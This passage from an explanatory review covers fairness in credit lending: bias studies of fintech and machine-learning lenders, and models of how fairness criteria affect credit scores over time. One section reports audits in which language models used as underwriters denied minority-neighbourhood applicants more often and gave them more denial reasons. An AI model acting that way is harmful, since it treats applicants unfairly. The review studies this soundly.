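Howell and colleagues also studied about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to lenders more or less at random. Fintech lenders were equally likely to fund Black-owned and other firms, but conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to fund Black-owned firms. When the marketplace sent an application to a conventional lender, a Black-owned firm was 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which automates the analysis of financial documents and supplied some of the data, but the marketplace data came from a different company.

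Bhutta and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear evidence that unexplained racial gaps in mortgage denials were smaller at fintech lenders. This is probably because almost all mortgage lenders already use automated recommendations and follow detailed rules. In the pandemic programme, overwhelmed staff set their own priorities, so automation had more human discretion to replace.

*Predictably unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to study what happens when a lender switches from a traditional statistical model to a machine-learning model that predicts default better. About 65% of White and Asian borrowers would gain from the new model, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers would. In a simulated credit market, the switch also widened differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

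Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations for the change in interest rates. A flexible model might predict a borrower's race from a combination of other facts, which they call triangulation, or it might capture more complicated relationships between those facts and default. They attribute most of the change to the second, so hiding race more thoroughly would probably not prevent it. Their result doesn't necessarily mean that the new model is biased, since some of the borrowers whose rates rise may previously have paid too little for their risk.

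### Language models as loan underwriters

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may also introduce bias through associations learned from text. In two early audits described by Agarwal and colleagues, researchers told a model each applicant's race directly. Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 mortgage applications based on 1,000 real ones, varying the applicant's race and credit score, and found racial disparities in its decisions. Cook and Kazinnik changed only the race of simulated applicants and found gaps larger than those in historical lending.

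Lenders are unlikely to put race in a prompt, so Agarwal and colleagues tested a more realistic clue, the applicant's neighbourhood. They took real applications from 2023 in five states and made two versions of each, giving 8,373 pairs. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other replaced its figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's own finances were the same in both versions.

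They gave both versions to four small, freely available models and asked them to approve or deny the loan. Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. Its largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications listed a White neighbourhood. A version of Llama adapted for finance also had large gaps, while Qwen2.5-7B had smaller ones. Mistral-7B treated the two versions almost equally.

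These figures show that some models will use a neighbourhood's racial makeup when they are given it, but they are a poor estimate of what would happen at a real lender. The prompt gave each neighbourhood's minority share but not the applicant's credit score, so the models had unusually little financial information. The sample also contained only applications that real lenders had rejected, yet the models approved many of them. Without repayment records, the audit cannot show whether those approvals were mistakes.

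When the models denied both versions of an application, they also usually gave more reasons for rejecting the one from the minority neighbourhood. Mistral did this in 12 of the 15 combinations, despite having almost no gap in its decisions. An audit of approval rates alone would miss this difference, which could matter to applicants because the stated reasons tell them what to fix before they apply again.

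Telling the models to be fair did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes increased them. Agarwal and colleagues tried a general instruction to avoid bias, an explicit order to ignore the neighbourhood, and a prompt that told the model to act as a fair lending examiner. Across the models, these instructions also widened the gap in the use of "Other" as a reason for denial, which gives an applicant almost nothing to correct or dispute.

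## Can a fairness criterion leave the group it protects worse off?

The criteria described so far apply to a lender's decisions at the moment it makes them, but a loan also changes the borrower's credit record. Repayment usually raises a credit score, while default lowers it. A rule that gives group A more loans therefore leads to more defaults in that group, and these may lower the group's scores by more than the repayments raise them.

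*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple model of this trade-off in a single round of lending. The model predicts a lending policy's delayed impact, which is the change in each group's average credit score once borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

### The one-step model

In the model, π(x) is the share of a group with credit score x, and ρ(x) is the probability that someone with that score would repay. This probability is the same in both groups, so the groups differ only in how their scores are distributed. As before, the lender's expected profit on a loan is ρ(x)G − (1 − ρ(x))L.

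The model adds the borrower's side. If repayment raises a score by c₊ points and default lowers it by c₋ points, the expected change for an approved applicant is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

A rejected applicant's score stays the same. If the lender approves a share τ(x) of the group's members with score x, the group's mean score changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where the sum runs over all scores.

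In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above the borrower's break-even point of 150/225, or two thirds. In the worked example, a loan raises the expected score by 63.75 points in the highest band and 41.25 in the second, but lowers it by 26.25 in the third and 127.5 in the lowest.

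### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots a group's mean score change against its approval rate. The lender approves the highest scores first, so the curve rises while each new borrower scores above the borrower's break-even point and falls after that. For group A in the worked example, the curve peaks at +14.6 points when 30% of the group get loans. It returns to zero at an approval rate of about 65%. If everyone in the group got a loan, the mean score would fall by 44 points.

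A policy causes active harm if it lowers the group's mean score. In the example, this happens when the lender approves more than 65% of group A. A policy causes relative harm if the mean score ends up lower than it would have under profit maximisation, even if the score rises. A lender can cause relative harm by approving too few people as well as too many.

### What Liu and colleagues prove

Profit maximisation causes no active harm if L/G is greater than c₋/c₊, which here means that a default costs the lender more than twice what a repaid loan earns. The lender then requires a higher probability of repayment than the borrower's score needs to break even, so every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score.

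The condition is plausible for ordinary bank loans, because the bank risks the amount it lends and earns only the interest. It is less plausible for very expensive credit, where the interest is large relative to the amount lent. If L equalled G, the lender would break even at a repayment probability of 50% and would lend to the third band, whose members would lose 26 points on average.

A policy that avoids active harm can still widen the gap between groups. With L = 4G, profit maximisation raises group A's mean score by 14.6 points and group B's by 46.5 points. In Liu and colleagues' view, their model captures the harm of being denied credit through this widening gap.

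Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise group A's mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Both criteria tie group A's approval rate to decisions about group B, whose members have different scores, so the resulting rate may fall anywhere on group A's outcome curve. Group A gains if the rate is somewhat higher than under profit maximisation but loses if it is far past the curve's peak.

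Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always safer than the other. Liu and colleagues found cases where demographic parity harms group A and equal opportunity helps it, and cases where the reverse is true. They also identify one setting that favours equal opportunity. In that setting, the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that group A's are all lower by a fixed amount, the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in group A with an above-average score would raise the group's mean. Equal opportunity can then avoid active harm in some cases where demographic parity causes it.

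### Why the ranking changes with the lender's losses

Suppose the lender keeps group B's cut-off at its most profitable level and changes only group A's. The table shows the results for the 1,000 applicants in group A.

| Rule | Approved when L = 4G | Mean score change | Approved when L = 10G | Mean score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 300 | +14.6 | 100 | +6.4 |
| Equal opportunity | 620 | +4.1 | 423 | +11.4 |
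| Demographic parity | 800 | −18.8 | 600 | +6.8 |

When L = 4G, profit maximisation is best for group A, and demographic parity causes the group active harm. When L = 10G, equal opportunity is best for group A and profit maximisation is worst.

If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan (L = 4G), it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. A borrower's expected score rises if their chance of repaying is above 67%. No band of applicants falls between these two thresholds, so the lender already approves exactly the people whose expected scores would rise. Any further loan would go to someone with at most a 55% chance of repaying, whose expected score would fall.

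With L = 10G, the lender's break-even point rises to 91%. The lender now rejects the 200 people in the second band, who would gain 41 points each on average. Under either fairness criterion, it would approve them. The lender also approves 600 people in group B instead of 800, so the criteria require fewer loans to group A. As a result, demographic parity no longer requires loans to the lowest band, where a loan does the most damage.

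These results also depend on the lender keeping group B's cut-off fixed. As shown earlier, a lender that can move both cut-offs meets either criterion at L = 4G by rejecting more group B applicants, at least when the groups are equally large. In that case, group A's mean score still rises by 14.6 points.

If group A makes up a fifth of all applicants and L = 4G, the lender meets demographic parity by approving 60% of each group, and group A's mean score rises by 6.8 points. With the same share of applicants and L = 10G, the lender approves 30% of each group, and group A's mean score rises by 14.6 points. At L = 4G, demographic parity causes active harm only if group A makes up less than about 7% of applicants. The lender then loses less by lending to some of group A's lowest band than by rejecting profitable applicants in group B. Liu and colleagues prove that this is a general risk for small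 groups.

### How equal opportunity can reduce lending to group A

When profit maximisation approves a smaller share of group A than of group B, demographic parity never gives group A fewer loans than profit maximisation does. Equal opportunity may give group A fewer loans if profit maximisation also approves a larger share of the applicants who would repay in group A than in group B. Liu and colleagues attribute this to high inequality within group A.

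*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example that can be illustrated with 300 people in each group and L = 2G. In group A, 100 people are certain to repay and 200 are certain to default. In group B, 200 people have a 75% chance of repaying and 100 have a 25% chance. A profit-maximising lender approves 100 people in group A and 200 in group B. Group A has the lower approval rate, but its true positive rate is 100%, compared with 86% in group B.

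The lender could equalise the true positive rates by approving the 100 riskiest people in group B, at an expected loss of 125G. Rejecting 14 people in group A who are certain to repay is much cheaper, at 14G, so group A gets 86 loans instead of 100. With Liu and colleagues' score changes, group A's mean score would rise by 21 points instead of 25.

Ben-Porat and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between what the regulator assumes people value and what they do value. Equal opportunity counts only loans to people who would repay, so in this example it identifies group B as disadvantaged, although group A is the disadvantaged group if everyone values a loan equally. They prove that a criterion cannot harm the disadvantaged group if both measures agree on which group that is. However, the proof assumes that a loan benefits borrowers on average, whatever their characteristics, so it does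 not rule out the harm in Liu and colleagues' model, where some borrowers are likely to default and lose credit-score points.

### The simulation with 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested their model on the Federal Reserve's 2003 sample, using a simulated population that was 18% Black and 82% White. They used the recorded repayment rate at each score for each race and the same score changes of +75 and −150 points.

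When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed their mean score by about as much as profit maximisation did, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it.

The simulation probably overstates the danger of an extra loan, because it counts defaults on any account rather than just the new loan. At a score of 620, the default rate on any account is 18%, which implies that a new loan raises the expected score by 34.5 points. The default rate on a particular new loan is 2%, which implies a gain of 70.5 points. Using defaults on new loans would therefore move the peak of the outcome curve towards a higher approval rate.

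### If the lender underestimates group A

Liu and colleagues prove that if a lender underestimates group A's creditworthiness, it approves too few of the group's members under profit maximisation and demographic parity. It also does so under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. Fairness criteria are then more likely to help, because lending to the group can increase further before it becomes harmful.

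In the worked example with L = 4G, suppose the lender thinks that 75% of group A's second band would repay, when the true figure is 85%. It approves only the highest band, and group A's mean score rises by 6.4 points instead of 14.6. Any approval rate between 10% and 60% would be better for the group than the lender's choice. With accurate scores, no approval rate would be better for the group than the profit-maximising one.

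The strength of this argument depends on whether the model overestimates or underestimates a group's risk. The race-blind model of the online platform's loans overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, so the argument is stronger for women, at least where these errors are typical.

### Maximising score gains directly

A lender that wants to improve group A's scores could do so directly instead of equalising a rate. Liu and colleagues propose that it choose the policy that raises group A's mean score most while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. The best policy is a score cut-off. The lender approves group A's applicants from the highest score down until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit.

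With L = 10G in the worked example, profit maximisation earns 315G. Approving group A's second band costs 130G and brings the gain in the group's mean score to its peak of 14.6 points. A lender willing to give up only 65G can approve half the band, for a gain of 10.5 points. Equal opportunity with group B's cut-off fixed costs 617G and raises group A's mean score by only 11.4 points, because many of the extra loans go to people who are likely to lose points.

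This proposal is not designed to produce equality. Even at group A's peak, group B's mean score rises by 38 points, so the gap between the groups grows. The lender also has to predict how loans will affect borrowers' scores, which is harder than counting approvals.

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, studied what happens when these predictions are wrong. Their team included all five authors of the 2018 paper. In their method, each applicant has a predicted profit p and a predicted welfare gain w, and the lender approves the applicant if

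(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0.

The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily welfare counts. Rolf and colleagues tested the method on data about abalone, a type of sea snail, where "welfare" meant harvesting older animals. Predictions based on only 33 examples still led to useful decisions. With 16 examples, the predictions were so poor that giving them any weight reduced actual welfare. A lender has far more data on past borrowers, but because of the selective labels problem, it may have none on the applicants it would approve for the first time.

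Rolf and colleagues also show that a profit-maximising lender under demographic parity behaves as if each loan to the disadvantaged group had positive welfare value and each loan to the advantaged group had negative value. In the worked example, this would assign the same benefit to a loan to someone in group A with a 10% chance of repaying as to a loan to someone with a 95% chance. Liu and colleagues' proposal replaces this implicit judgement with an explicit prediction, but someone still has to decide what counts as welfare.

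### What if rejection is costly?

The model assumes that rejection leaves an applicant's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rejection may lower a score slightly, and show how to include this effect. Valdrighi and colleagues assume a much larger drop of 50 points in their version. Applying that drop to the worked example, with group B's cut-off fixed, changes the results considerably.

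| Rule | Group A's mean change when L = 4G | Group A's mean change when L = 10G |
|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | −20.4 | −38.6 |
| Equal opportunity | −14.8 | −17.4 |
| Demographic parity | −28.8 | −13.3 |

Profit maximisation now causes active harm in both cases. Equal opportunity is best for group A when L = 4G, and demographic parity is best when L = 10G. A loan now gives an applicant a higher expected score than a rejection if the chance of repayment is above 44%, so applicants in the third band are better off, on average, with a loan.

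A loss of 50 points looks high if it includes only the effect of applying. The study of credit checks discussed earlier found an average drop of five points, and a lender may run such a check whether or not it approves the loan. In the worked example with L = 4G, a rejection would have to lower an applicant's score by about 33 points before equal opportunity became better for group A than profit maximisation. But a rejected applicant may also turn to a payday lender or lose the chance to build a credit history. These losses could be much larger than the effect of a credit check, and we cannot work out their size from the model's assumptions.

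Valdrighi and colleagues also consider whether lending to more of the disadvantaged group could benefit the lender later. An applicant at the lender's break-even point brings no expected profit today. If they repay, their score rises and their next loan is likely to be profitable. If they default, the lender can reject their next application. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore improve the lender's later results.

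In simulations with the 2003 scores and L = 5G, this happened when the fairness rule lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the White cut-off unchanged. It did not happen when the rule also made the lender stricter with White applicants, who were the majority. These comparisons cover only the lender's results after scores have changed and leave out the cost of the extra first-round loans, so they do not show that the policy pays for itself overall.

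### Is a higher average score the same as being better off?

A credit score does not measure what a person gains from a loan. A borrower might use a loan to buy a car and get a better job, but still default later. Another might repay on time by going without necessities.

The group average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. With L = 4G and group B's cut-off fixed, equal opportunity adds 167 repaid loans and 153 defaults in group A. The average rises by less than under profit maximisation because each default counts twice as much as a repayment, but more people end up with higher scores. Whether that justifies the extra defaults is a moral question, which the average can't answer.

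Liu and colleagues note that their theorems also hold for measures of well-being other than credit scores. But a different measure could change which policy is best. If getting a loan is good in itself, however it turns out, the most generous policy is best for group A. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, argue that decision-makers should state their ethical goal, their metric for it and the long-term effects they expect. By that standard, the lender would have to explain why it cares about credit scores before claiming that a fairness criterion does harm.

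A lender's own results may be even less informative about borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending in which repayment did not raise scores and each default lowered them by 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, Black applicants' average chance of repayment fell, but the lender's decisions in the next round became more accurate because the people who had defaulted now had such low scores that the lender could correctly reject them.

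### How much depends on 75 and 150?

Liu and colleagues chose the score changes of +75 and −150 points rather than estimating them from borrowers' records. They applied the same changes to everyone except people at the ends of the score range. The conclusions about harm are sensitive to this choice.

Valdrighi and colleagues used three values for the gain from repayment, ranging from 37.5 to 150 points. The table applies these values to group A in the worked example. It assumes L = 4G, a fixed cut-off for group B, and a loss of 150 points for default and none for rejection.

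| Gain from repayment | Borrower's break-even point | Profit maximisation | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 80% | +4.7 | −12.1 | −35.6 |
| 75 points | 67% | +14.6 | +4.1 | −18.8 |
| 150 points | 50% | +34.5 | +36.5 | +15.0 |

With the smallest assumed score gain from repayment, both fairness criteria cause active harm. With the largest, neither does, and equal opportunity is slightly better for group A than profit maximisation. The lender approves the same people in every row, so the results differ only because the assumed gain does.

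## What happens when lending and repayment repeat over many rounds?

Liu and colleagues' model covers only one round of loans, but a lender deals with many of the same people again, and its earlier decisions may have changed them. Borrowers' scores will have risen if they repaid and fallen if they defaulted. Other people will have decided whether becoming creditworthy is worth the effort, which depends on how the lender treats creditworthy applicants. Some rejected applicants will have stopped applying.

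Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where a deployed model changes the data it is later used on. A lending policy that is best for today's applicants may not be best for the population it produces. A policy is "stable" if it is the best choice for the population it produces, so the lender has no reason to change it when retraining the model. Another policy might still have produced a better population. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the models that researchers have built to study these effects.

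### When scores move with every loan

A simulation by D'Amour and other researchers at Google extends the one-step model to 100 steps, so borrowers can apply again with their new scores (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). One simulated bank maximises profit, and another maximises profit subject to equal opportunity.

The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. The group's average score ended up further behind than under the profit-maximising bank, but the group also received many more loans. Whether it was better or worse off depends on whether scores or access to loans matter more.

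The worked example gives a similar result. Suppose a repaid loan moves a borrower up one band, a default moves the borrower down one, and rejected applicants stay put. The lender approves either group A's top two bands, as it does when L = 4G, or its top three, which is close to what equal opportunity first requires.

| Group A after four rounds | Top two bands approved | Top three bands approved |
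|---|---|---|
| Total loans received | 1,107 | 1,957 |
| People in the highest band | 253 | 410 |
| People in the lowest band | 400 | 562 |
| Base rate | 47.5% | 46.8% |

The more generous policy leaves more people at both ends of the scale and slightly lowers the base rate. A borrower in the third band has a 55% chance of moving up, which raises their chance of repaying by 30 percentage points, and a 45% chance of moving down, which lowers it by 45. On average, their chance of repaying falls by 3.75 points. In this model, a fairness constraint narrows the gap over one round if the extra borrowers gain on average, and widens it if they lose.

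In the long run, either policy shuts out every borrower. Each one eventually has enough bad luck to fall below the cut-off, and rejected applicants cannot improve their scores to return. This happens slowly in the example, where the stricter policy soon loses only about two of group A's borrowers per round. The result is also partly an artefact of the model, since real credit files eventually drop old defaults.

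D'Amour and colleagues also found that groups can have equal true positive rates in every round but unequal rates overall. Suppose the lender approves 50% of the people who would repay in each group in the first year, and 90% in the second. If group A has 200 applicants who would repay in the first year and 100 in the second, its overall rate is 63%. Group B, with 100 and then 200, has an overall rate of 77%. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) therefore measures the true positive rate over all rounds together, along with each group's total loans and the distance between the groups' score distributions.

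### Is it worth becoming creditworthy?

In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published a model of hiring in which workers decide whether to acquire skills. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, restate it for machine learning. Applied to loans, the model has people pay a cost to become creditworthy, perhaps by clearing old debts. They get a loan with a probability equal to the true positive rate if they do this, and to the false positive rate if they don't. If a loan is worth w to them, the group's next base rate is

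E(w × (true positive rate − false positive rate)),

where E(c) is the share of the group whose cost is at most c. In equilibrium, the lender's policy is the most profitable one for the current base rate, and that policy produces the same base rate again.

Two identical groups can end up in different equilibria. Suppose a lender checks each applicant. Of those who would repay, 40% pass and 60% get an unclear result. Of those who would default, 30% get an unclear result and 70% fail. A loan is worth $1,000 to every applicant, and the cost of becoming creditworthy is spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 in both groups. The lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying.

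If 40% of group A is creditworthy, an applicant with an unclear test result has a 57% chance of repaying, so the lender approves only those who pass. Becoming creditworthy then raises a person's chance of a loan from zero to 40%. That increase is worth $400, so 40% of the group becomes creditworthy. If 70% of group B is creditworthy, an applicant with an unclear result has an 82% chance of repaying, and the lender rejects only those who fail. Becoming creditworthy now raises the chance of a loan from 30% to 100%, so 70% of the group becomes creditworthy. The lender's estimates of creditworthiness are correct for both groups, although its own policy created the difference between them.

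Suppose a regulator imposes a fairness criterion and the lender leaves its treatment of group B unchanged. Under equal opportunity, the lender must also approve applicants with unclear results in group A. Group A's base rate rises to 70%, and the lender would keep the new policy even if the regulator withdrew the rule.

Demographic parity has the opposite effect. The lender approves 79% of group B, and to match this in group A it must also approve half of those who fail the check. People in group A who would default have a 65% chance of a loan, so becoming creditworthy raises that chance by only 35 percentage points. Group A's base rate falls to 35% in the next round and eventually settles at 30%. In this example, a constraint narrows the gap if it increases the difference between group A's true and false positive rates, and widens the gap if it reduces that difference.

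### Can a lender remove the conflict between criteria?

The fairness criteria conflict because the groups differ in their base rates, the share of members who would repay. If a lender's policy influences who becomes creditworthy, the lender could in principle equalize the base rates and remove the conflict. Somerstep and colleagues studied when a policy can do this in the long run while also equalizing the groups' approval rates, error rates and rates of repayment among approved borrowers.

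They prove that a lender with only one cut-off per group cannot equalize both error rates and the share of people who become creditworthy if becoming creditworthy costs one group more, or if one group starts out behind. Suppose the cost of becoming creditworthy runs up to $1,250 in group A, instead of $1,000. If both groups face group B's error rates, everyone gains $700 before costs by becoming creditworthy, but only 56% of group A does so, compared with 70% of group B. To reach 70% in group A, the gap between its true and false positive rates would have to be 87.5 percentage points instead of 70, so its error rates could not match group B's.

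A lender that uses several facts about each applicant has more freedom. Applicants can change some of these facts, such as how much they owe, but not others, such as when they opened their first account. The weight on debt affects how much people gain by paying it down, and therefore how many become creditworthy. The weight on account age affects who gets approved without changing anyone's behaviour. The lender can use the weights on changeable facts to equalise base rates and the weights on fixed facts to equalise error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many policies achieve both if the lender has enough facts of each kind.

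For this to work, the lender must set separate weights for each group and know how applicants will respond to any policy. The changes applicants make must also improve their ability to repay, not just their scores. The proof assumes that the facts about applicants are normally distributed and that the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort. It also covers only one source of inequality at a time, although a simulation with both sources came close to meeting all the criteria.

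Somerstep and colleagues model a labour market in which workers respond to a single employer's policy. A borrower who can choose among many lenders has less reason to respond to any one of them. They also look only at the final state, so the policy might treat the groups very unequally for years before reaching it. Their claim that the approach can achieve reform without unequal treatment is true only of the resulting statistics. The policy gives the same facts different weight depending on an applicant's group, which US lenders generally cannot do with race.

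### Does a loan help people or make them complacent?

Coate and Loury assume that people improve in order to get a loan. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, leave the motive open and use only the probability that a person would repay next time, given whether they would repay now and whether they get a loan. If α is a group's base rate, its next base rate is

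g₀(1 − α) + g₁α.

Among people who would default now, g₀ is the share who would repay next time. Among those who would repay now, g₁ is the share who still would next time. Both depend on how many people in each category get loans. In equilibrium, the base rate of people who would repay, α, stays the same from one round to the next, so α = g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀).

Approval might give people resources that help them repay in future, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it might leave them with less reason to try, which they call "lack of motivation". The table uses invented probabilities for each case and two fixed policies. The strict policy has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, while the generous policy has rates of 80% and 30%.

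| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, rejected: chance of repaying next time | 20% | 40% |
| Would default, approved: chance of repaying next time | 40% | 20% |
| Would repay, rejected: chance of repaying next time | 60% | 90% |
| Would repay, approved: chance of repaying next time | 90% | 60% |
| Long-run base rate, strict policy | 50% | 58% |
| Long-run base rate, generous policy | 62% | 50% |

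Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a lender that chooses its most profitable policy anew in each round. They assume there is only one equilibrium and that the people who would repay have the same distribution of scores in both groups, as do the people who would default, so the groups differ only in how they respond to decisions. Under these assumptions, demographic parity and equal opportunity each narrow the gap in base rates or leave it unchanged if the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged if lack of motivation dominates. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other in either case.

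The results change if the groups respond identically but have different distributions of scores. Suppose people who would default tend to score lower in group A than in group B, while people who would repay score the same in both. If the leg-up effect dominates and loans are profitable enough, equal opportunity still narrows the gap in base rates. Demographic parity may narrow it too, but it may also leave group B with the lower base rate. If the base rates would have become equal without either criterion, imposing either one makes them unequal.

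Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations that started from the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit scores and assumed a leg-up effect. Demographic parity generally brought the repayment rates of Black and White people closer together than equal opportunity did. When creditworthy people were unlikely to remain so after a rejection, equal opportunity could widen the gap. The scores were real, but the researchers chose the probabilities that determined how people's creditworthiness changed.

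A group's base rate may also never settle. In a separate simulation based on criminal records, Zhang and colleagues tried 125 sets of probabilities in which lack of motivation dominated. Without a fairness constraint, the rate kept oscillating in 29% of them.

### Applicants who stop applying

A lender can also change who applies without changing anyone's ability to repay. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), an earlier paper by Zhang and others, models this. If a group has N applicants, a share r of them returns and b new people arrive, the next round has rN + b applicants. If r and b stay constant, the number of applicants settles at b/(1 − r).

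Small differences in the share of applicants who return can lead to large differences in group size. Suppose 95% of approved applicants and 75% of rejected applicants come back, and 100 new people join each group in every round. If the single cut-off approves 30% of group A and 80% of group B, group A settles at 526 applicants and group B at 1,111. Approving 62% of group A, as equal opportunity initially requires, would raise group A to 794 applicants. Approving 80% of both groups, which satisfies demographic parity, would make them equal in size.

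But people may leave for other reasons, which may require a different criterion. Suppose they leave when the lender misjudges them, and the lender must use the same cut-off for both groups. It chooses the cut-off that makes the fewest errors overall, which mostly suits the larger group. More people leave the smaller group, so the next cut-off suits that group even less. The 2019 paper shows that common fairness criteria can let this continue until a group almost disappears from the pool. A constraint narrows the size gap between the groups only if it brings their return rates closer together, so a regulator would need to know why people leave.

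*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates bank customers who belong to a social network and opt out when they think the bank is unfair. A model based on causal fairness, which considers how group membership causes a decision, kept retention rates balanced across groups and had lower long-term unfairness.

### When more weight on fairness helps both sides

Lending slightly below the break-even point can improve a lender's later results, and Valdrighi and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their lender chooses the cut-offs that minimise

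(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight on fairness, from 0 to 1. On today's applicants, a higher weight can never reduce the lender's loss. The researchers then let scores change and apply each policy again to the population it has produced. A policy with a higher weight is better overall if neither the lender's loss nor unfairness is higher than under the original policy, and at least one of them is lower.

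If a lender loses L on a default and earns G on a repaid loan, with L = 5G, an applicant at the break-even point has an 83.3% chance of repaying. The first loan to this applicant has an expected profit of zero. If repaying it raises their chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, that next loan has an expected profit of 0.4G. The lender rejects them if they default on the first loan, so accepting them at first adds 0.833 × 0.4G, or about 0.33G, to the expected profit in the next round. In general, the gain from accepting such an applicant is L × (chance of repaying after a repaid loan − break-even point).

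Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when this gain is positive for group A, giving fairness zero or sufficiently small weight is never the best choice. The result holds for "Rawlsian" fairness, which aims to lower the rejection rate of the worse-off group and never makes the lender stricter with anyone.

"Egalitarian" fairness aims to close the gap in rejection rates, so the lender may also become stricter with group B and lose break-even applicants there who would have become more profitable. The lender benefits from egalitarian fairness only if it gains more in group A than it loses in group B. Guaranteeing that unfairness does not increase also requires that group A not end up with the lower rejection rate.

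The researchers tested the theory on 500,000 applicants simulated from the 2003 scores, 12% of them Black and 88% White. A default again lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered it by 50. With Rawlsian fairness and L = 5G, every weight below the one shown was worse than at least one higher weight.

| Gain from repayment | Minimum weight on fairness | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
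|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | about 550 |

The more a repaid loan helps a borrower, the stronger the case for lending below the profit-maximising cut-off of about 655. Under egalitarian fairness, the cut-off for White applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4, and with a repayment gain of 75 points the lender did best with no weight on fairness. These weights can't be read as amounts of money, because the researchers rescaled profit and unfairness before combining them.

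"Better for both sides" has a narrow meaning here. The comparison counts only rejections for applicants and omits the lender's first-round costs. The simulation also applies each policy to the changed population only once, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue.

The lender's results can even improve because applicants have become worse off. Suppose the lender counts errors instead of profit and weights both kinds equally. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender has a 50% chance of error whether it approves or rejects them. If they get a loan and default, their chance of repaying might fall to 20%, and the lender can then reject them with only a 20% chance of error. Even if repaying would leave their chance at 50%, approving them the first time lowers the lender's expected error rate in the next round from 50% to 35%.

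This explains why the lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation became more accurate without any gain from repayment. When the researchers measured profit instead, the lender gained nothing from the extra loans. A lender that monitors only accuracy could therefore mistake harm to borrowers for an improvement in its model.

### Which conclusions survive a different update rule?

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for checking how much a lender's conclusions depend on such assumptions before it deploys a model. The developer supplies a dataset, a fairness criterion, the policies under consideration and a range of assumptions about how people respond. For loans, the tool draws changes in credit scores at random, with separate distributions for approvals and rejections. It simulates each combination of policy and assumptions repeatedly until the average result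 is reasonably precise, then ranks the policy choices and assumptions by their effect on long-term fairness. The aim is to find what matters most, because She and colleagues do not expect the developer to have an accurate model of borrowers.

In the models of scores, investment and qualification, equalising a rate in every round does not guarantee that the groups become equally creditworthy. The ranking of the criteria differs between models. Demographic parity does worse than equal opportunity in the investment example, but generally does better in Zhang and colleagues' credit simulations. Demographic parity also equalises the number of applicants across groups if people leave because they are rejected.

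The case for lending slightly below the break-even point also depends on how loans affect borrowers. In Valdrighi and colleagues' model, it holds when repayment makes a borrower more likely to repay again. If approval mainly reduces people's motivation, even these loans lower the base rate. If approval mainly improves their prospects, even loans to people who will default this time can raise the base rate, which cannot happen in a model where every default lowers a score.

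Some simulations have the answers to important questions built into their assumptions. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) tracks wealth instead of credit scores and assigns default probabilities of 5% to 25% by wealth rank within each sex, so men and women have the same average risk of default whatever their difference in wealth. Zhang and colleagues warn that the probabilities in their own model can be extremely hard to measure, and that small changes in them can reverse the conclusions.

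## Does receiving a loan raise or lower a real borrower's later credit score?

The feedback models, including recent ones, depend on assumptions about how loans change credit scores. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, each repayment raises a score by one unit, each default lowers it by one, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) raises the score of everyone who gets a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues call the dynamics in their model stylised.

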